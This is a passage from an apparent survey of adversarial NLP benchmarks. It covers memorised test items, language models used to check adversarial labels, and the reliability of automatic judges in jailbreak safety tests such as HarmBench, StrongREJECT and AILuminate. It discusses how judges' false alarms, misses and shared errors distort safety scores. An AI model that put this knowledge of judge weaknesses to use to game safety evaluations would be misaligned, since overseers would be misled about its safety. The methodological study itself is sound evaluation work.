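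Memorised answers are a bigger concern for later models. According to Wang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021. The paper introducing Adversarial GLUE appeared that November, so memorisation of the altered items probably had little effect on the 2023 scores. Any model trained since January 2024 may have had the whole test set, including its labels, in its training data.

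The original GLUE items are a separate problem because they had been public for much longer. Wang, Hu and colleagues avoided GLUE in another part of their study because ChatGPT might have been trained on all of it. Adversarial GLUE copies most of its labels from GLUE, so a model that has memorised "the acting is amateurish" as negative could give the recorded answer for any altered version it can match to the original. It would get credit for the version with "amateirish" without processing the typo correctly, and for the version with "enthusiastic", where the recorded answer is wrong.

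Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the published training data of an earlier version of OLMo for runs of 13 words from each ANLI item. They found the premises of 72% of round 1 items, 71% of round 2 and 34% of round 3. The high overlap in the first two rounds is unsurprising because their premises came from Wikipedia. The search found only 18 of 719 long hypotheses (totals computed), which suggests that OLMo was trained on many of the passages but few of the finished items. The search would miss reworded copies, and it covers only one family of models.

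In another check, the team hid a word from each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. The model did so for 59% to 69% of ANLI items, but this is not clear evidence of memorisation because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence of the pair. When the team hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 27% and 34%, about the same as for MNLI.

They also compared how much accuracy OLMo and the other open models lost on damaged texts when the premise was in OLMo's training data and when it wasn't. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and those went in both directions. This is evidence against memory explaining how models cope with missing words, but it doesn't show whether having read a passage helps with the intact item. With the premise removed, GPT-4o kept 37% of its advantage over guessing on ANLI and 26% on MNLI. It may have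 known the facts, picked up clues in the hypotheses or recognised some of the items, but the score alone can't show which.

New test items avoid the problem of memorization for a while. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and all eight language models scored between 93% and 100% on the ones written for the test. Models can therefore do well on ordinary inference items without having seen them. But nobody wrote these items to fool a model, and the team kept only those on which every reader agreed with the intended label, so the results can't show how much of a model's ANLI score comes from memory. Measuring that would require a new round of adversarial items, written with the same kind of passages and checks as the old rounds.

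## Replacing human checkers with language models

New adversarial items need checking, and paying people to read them all is expensive. A language model could instead choose a label for each altered text from the list of possible labels, without seeing the recorded one. Software would keep the item only if the two labels matched. For example, if "the acting is enthusiastic" were labelled "negative", a competent checker would answer "positive", and the software would drop the item. This filter could cover all 1.5 million attacks in TCAB, which would cost about $860,000 to check by hand.

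### Filters that only measure similarity

Earlier automatic filters measured how much a text had changed but did not check whether its meaning had stayed the same. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) had chat models alter GLUE items so that the same models would misclassify them. Their filter reused Adversarial GLUE's 15% limit on changed words and, for edits to whole sentences, required a BERTScore at least as high as that benchmark's average on the same task. They replaced any rejected text with the original.

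One of their printed examples changes "unless you enjoy really bad movies" to "unless you enjoy really sad movies". This changes only one word in eleven, well within the limit, but the reviewer no longer calls the film bad. The opening word, "unfortunately", still suggests a complaint, so readers might well disagree about the label, and the filter cannot detect this.

The instructions make changes in meaning more likely because they require the model to write a sentence that keeps the original meaning but belongs to a different class. The model can change the class by reversing the review's sentiment, which BERTScore may not detect.

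Xu and colleagues also applied the 15% limit to AdvGLUE++, and attacks then succeeded against GPT-3.5 only 6.6% of the time on average. In *DecodingTrust*, the same model had got 40% to 51% of the unfiltered items wrong. The two measures differ, and a rejected attack counts as a failed attack in the first, but so large a drop suggests that many AdvGLUE++ items changed more words than Adversarial GLUE's limit allows.

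### How often language models agree with readers

A checker that reads the text could catch changes that these filters miss. There is little direct evidence on altered sentences, and the closest recent comparisons come from related tasks.

The highest agreement between a language model and human annotators comes from *CamoDocs* (2026), which studied planted documents meant to mislead question-answering systems. They agreed 96.4% of the time on whether a system's output gave the correct answer. The annotators were shown the correct answer and the attacker's preferred wrong answer and only had to compare the output with them, whereas a label checker has to work out the correct answer from a damaged text.

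*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) is closer to that task. A language model judged whether texts were hateful, and it matched the human labels on 86.4% of an existing collection of 7,838 texts and on 87.6% of 900 newer ones. On texts written by OPT, an older language model, most of the mismatches were harmless texts that the judge labelled hateful. This kind of error would be especially damaging in a filter for attacks on toxic comments. If an attack has removed the insult, a checker that labels texts hateful too readily will confirm the old label and let the invalid item through.

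Human annotators disagree with each other, so it isn't realistic to expect a language model to match them on every item. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents' memory, two people labeled 200 items and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 88.5% of the items, and a language model matched the final labels on 90%. The study concludes that the model is about as reliable as an individual annotator.

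That conclusion is slightly generous. If there were two possible answers, the third person sided with one annotator in every dispute, so each annotator matched the final labels about 94% of the time on average (computed), an error rate of about 6% against the model's 10%. Some of this gap exists because the annotators' own votes helped set the final labels. A fairer comparison would hold out one annotator at a time and see whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding when a model may replace human annotators.

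Language models could make checking much cheaper. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 labelled more accurately than hired annotators on four of five kinds of task, at about a twentieth of the cost.

The effect of a checker's errors on a test set depends on how many of the candidates are invalid. Suppose a checker misjudges 10% of valid items and 10% of invalid ones. Readers rejected 22% of TextBugger's film-review candidates for Adversarial GLUE. If all of those were invalid, 3% of the items the checker accepted would be invalid. In the TCAB audit, 69% of BAE's attacks on SST-2 no longer fit their original label. The same checker would reduce that share to 20%, which is still too high for a test of strong models. The 3% and 20% figures are calculated from these rates.

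These calculations assume that a language model checks adversarial text as well as it handles the texts in the agreement studies. This assumption is optimistic, because every valid adversarial example has already fooled at least one model.

### When the checker and the tested model make the same mistakes

A more serious problem arises if the checker shares the tested model's weaknesses, because their shared errors raise the model's score. When both misread a valid item, the checker rejects it, and the test loses an item the model would have failed. When both misread an invalid item, the checker confirms the wrong label, and the model gets credit for a wrong answer.

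For example, suppose that 700 of 1,000 candidates with two possible labels are valid and 300 have the wrong label. The tested model and the checker each misread 20% of the items in both groups, so the model's true accuracy on valid items is 80%. The checker keeps the 560 valid items it reads correctly and the 60 invalid ones it misreads. The table gives computed values for how the tested model would score on these 620 items.

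| How the checker's mistakes relate to the tested model's | Valid items kept | Invalid items kept | Tested model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 560 | 60 | 74% |
| Partly shared | 560 | 60 | 87% |
| Identical | 560 | 60 | 100% |

In the middle row, the checker misreads 60% of the items that the tested model misreads and 10% of the rest. In the bottom row, the model is in effect checking its own test. It scores 100% because the filter keeps only items on which its answer matches the recorded label. A model that never misread anything would rank below the checker, with a score of 90% on the same 620 items, because its answers would not match the 60 wrong labels.

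The filter still cuts the share of wrong labels from 30% to under 10%, and it does so equally well in all three rows. The checker also agrees with careful readers 80% of the time in each row, so an overall agreement rate can't show whether a checker shares the tested model's mistakes. Human reviewers of the finished test set couldn't tell either, because they would find 60 bad items in every case and never see the valid ones that the checker threw out.

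Researchers have to draw the human sample at random from the candidates before filtering. Readers would label it, and researchers would compare the checker's error rate on items that the tested model mislabeled with its error rate on the rest. In a sample of 200, the tested model would mislabel about 40. The checker would mislabel about 8 of those 40 if the two models' mistakes were unrelated and about 24 if they were partly shared, as in the middle row, so the difference would be obvious. At the TCAB audit's price of 57 cents per text, the readers would cost about $115 (all computed). Detecting a weaker overlap in mistakes would take a larger sample. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each tested model, but they could reuse the readers' labels.

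A checker from a different developer should share fewer weaknesses with the model being tested, but models trained on similar text may still have some in common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists a separate problem with automated judging, which is that models prefer their own output. This bias could also raise the scores of models related to the checker.

### Test sets of harmful requests

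Researchers already rely heavily on models to judge the results of another kind of adversarial test, the *jailbreak*, which tries to make a chat model answer a harmful request that it should refuse. The altered request doesn't need to preserve a label and may be unreadable. The judging model decides whether the chat model's response was harmful.

Researchers can't reuse human labels here as they can in a classification test, because every new model produces new responses that a person or another model has to judge.

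Three test sets from 2024 took different approaches. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller set with a public record of submitted attacks. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how useful a response would be to someone with harmful aims, as well as whether the model had refused.

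| Set | Requests | Who wrote them | Human labels | Agreement of its chosen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 or 510, depending on the count | People | Used to train a judge model to approximate human judgement | Comparable to GPT-4's |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 55% new, 45% from earlier sets | Majority of three experts on 200 responses, plus 100 harmless examples | 90.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 70% new, the rest from earlier work; language models helped to generate some | Median of five paid labellers on 1,361 responses | Average error of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

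The description of HarmBench's judge comes from *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026). The count of 510 comes from the first version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and probably includes requests with images.

Souly and colleagues give the clearest comparison of costs. They spent $2,500 on human labels, or about $1.84 per response. Their automatic judge, a small OpenAI model given a scoring guide, could score responses from a dozen attack methods on all 313 requests for less than a dollar, or under 0.03 cents per response. Human labels therefore cost several thousand times as much per response. Both per-response costs are calculated from the reported figures.

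Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges on the same 300 examples. The experts agreed on about 95% of the 200 jailbreak responses. In the table, false alarms are harmless examples that the judge labeled harmful, and misses are harmful examples that it labeled harmless.

| Judge | Agreement with people | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
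| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

A judge's agreement with people can be misleading on its own. About 110 of the 300 examples were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have agreed with people 63% of the time (both figures computed). Llama Guard missed most of the harmful responses and still reached 72% agreement.

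Souly and colleagues found a similar effect with OpenAI's moderation tool. Its average error over all responses (0.197) was lower than that of five older judges, mainly because most responses were harmless and it flagged few of them. On the responses that people considered at least somewhat harmful, its average error was 0.761, the highest of any judge.

A judge can also do well in one study and poorly in another. HarmBench's judge had the second-lowest agreement rate among the language models in JailbreakBench's comparison, but Souly and colleagues found it nearly as accurate as their own judge, with an average error of 0.090 and almost no overall bias. The two teams used different responses and asked people different questions, so neither result establishes how accurate the judge is in general.

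Sometimes the request itself is hard to classify. In *CASE-Bench* (2025), Sun, Zhan and colleagues paired each of 450 requests with one context that made answering safe and one that made it unsafe. About 21 people labelled each of the 900 items. In results hosted by Stanford's AIMS Lab, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority label on 89.5% of items and Llama-3-70B on 86.1%. These figures are similar to the agreement rates for hate speech, even though the larger panels should have made the human labels steadier.

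### Comparing success rates between models and studies

A judge's errors matter most when they fall unevenly on the models under comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the success rate that a judge will report, on average, as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of harmful responses, TPR is the share of harmful responses the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. This is the earlier label-error formula with separate rates for missed harmful responses and false alarms.

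In their example, two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But its labels give a success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while catching 90% and wrongly flagging 30% for the second (computed). Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and testing more requests would only make the false difference look more certain.

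Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two common judges, HarmBench's and a small model from StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 responses from 25 models. StrongREJECT's judge was bound to report lower success rates because it uses a stricter definition of success. But the gap between the judges varied widely, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Even four models built from the same base model had noticeably different gaps. The team had no human labels for these responses, so they could tell that at least one judge was wrong but not which.

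They also reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. The automatic judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38). The judge's figures were too low for both models, by 11 points for Claude and by less than 5 for o1.

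Both significance tests treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of requests. A paired test would be better, but it probably wouldn't make the human result significant. The two-point difference is about six of the 313 requests, so it would be significant only if the models differed on no more than nine (computed).

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. That should expose a judge that fails badly, but it may miss a smaller bias. To tell a 16% false-alarm rate from a 30% one with 80% power, researchers would need about 140 harmless responses from each system (computed).

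Studies also count success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the second had one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a model that gives 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false "success" (computed, assuming independent errors).

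The requests can be invalid too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful political requests in a published test set and judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable ones is wrongly counted as unsafe, just as a model is wrongly counted as fragile when it correctly calls "the acting is enthusiastic" positive.

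### AILuminate

Test sets in this field are usually small, with 100 to 500 requests according to Beyer and colleagues. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 tries are compatible with a true success rate from 42% to 58%. They argue for larger sets of good quality, but acknowledge that some attacks take hundreds of thousands of model queries per request.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest attempts so far, a benchmark from the association MLCommons with 24,000 requests covering 12 kinds of hazard. Half are for practice and half for official grading. Three contractors wrote the requests, and 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 for realism. The team calls the requests "human-created", but a person may not have written every request from scratch, because the team let the contractors produce variants of their own seed requests and asked them to record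 whether a language model had written any part.

People label only a small share of the responses. Three raters read each response sampled for the judges' training data, and the majority decided its label. Several language models then jointly judge the responses to the full set, partly to prevent any one developer's judge from favouring that developer's systems. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a judge has to recognise harmful responses better than the system it tests. They argue that this is achievable because the judge needs to work only on this benchmark's known requests.

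Even so, they consider the judge's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed it to miss as few harmful responses as possible, which gives it a high false-alarm rate. The top grade, "Excellent", requires harmful responses to no more than 0.1% of requests. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of a perfectly safe system's responses, the system's measured rate would be ten times that limit. With 12,000 requests, the sampling margin on a 1% rate is only about 0.2 percentage points (both figures computed).

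For the lower grades, AILuminate divides a system's rate of harmful responses by that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues say this largely offsets the judge's bias because the judge makes the same kind of errors on both, but the correction is incomplete. Suppose a system gives harmful responses 1% of the time and the reference 2%, which should earn the system a "Very Good" grade. If the judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, the reported rates are 4.0% and 4.9%. Their ratio is 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the system drops to "Good" (computed). The reported error bands can also span more than one grade, and improving the judge would narrow them more than adding requests would.
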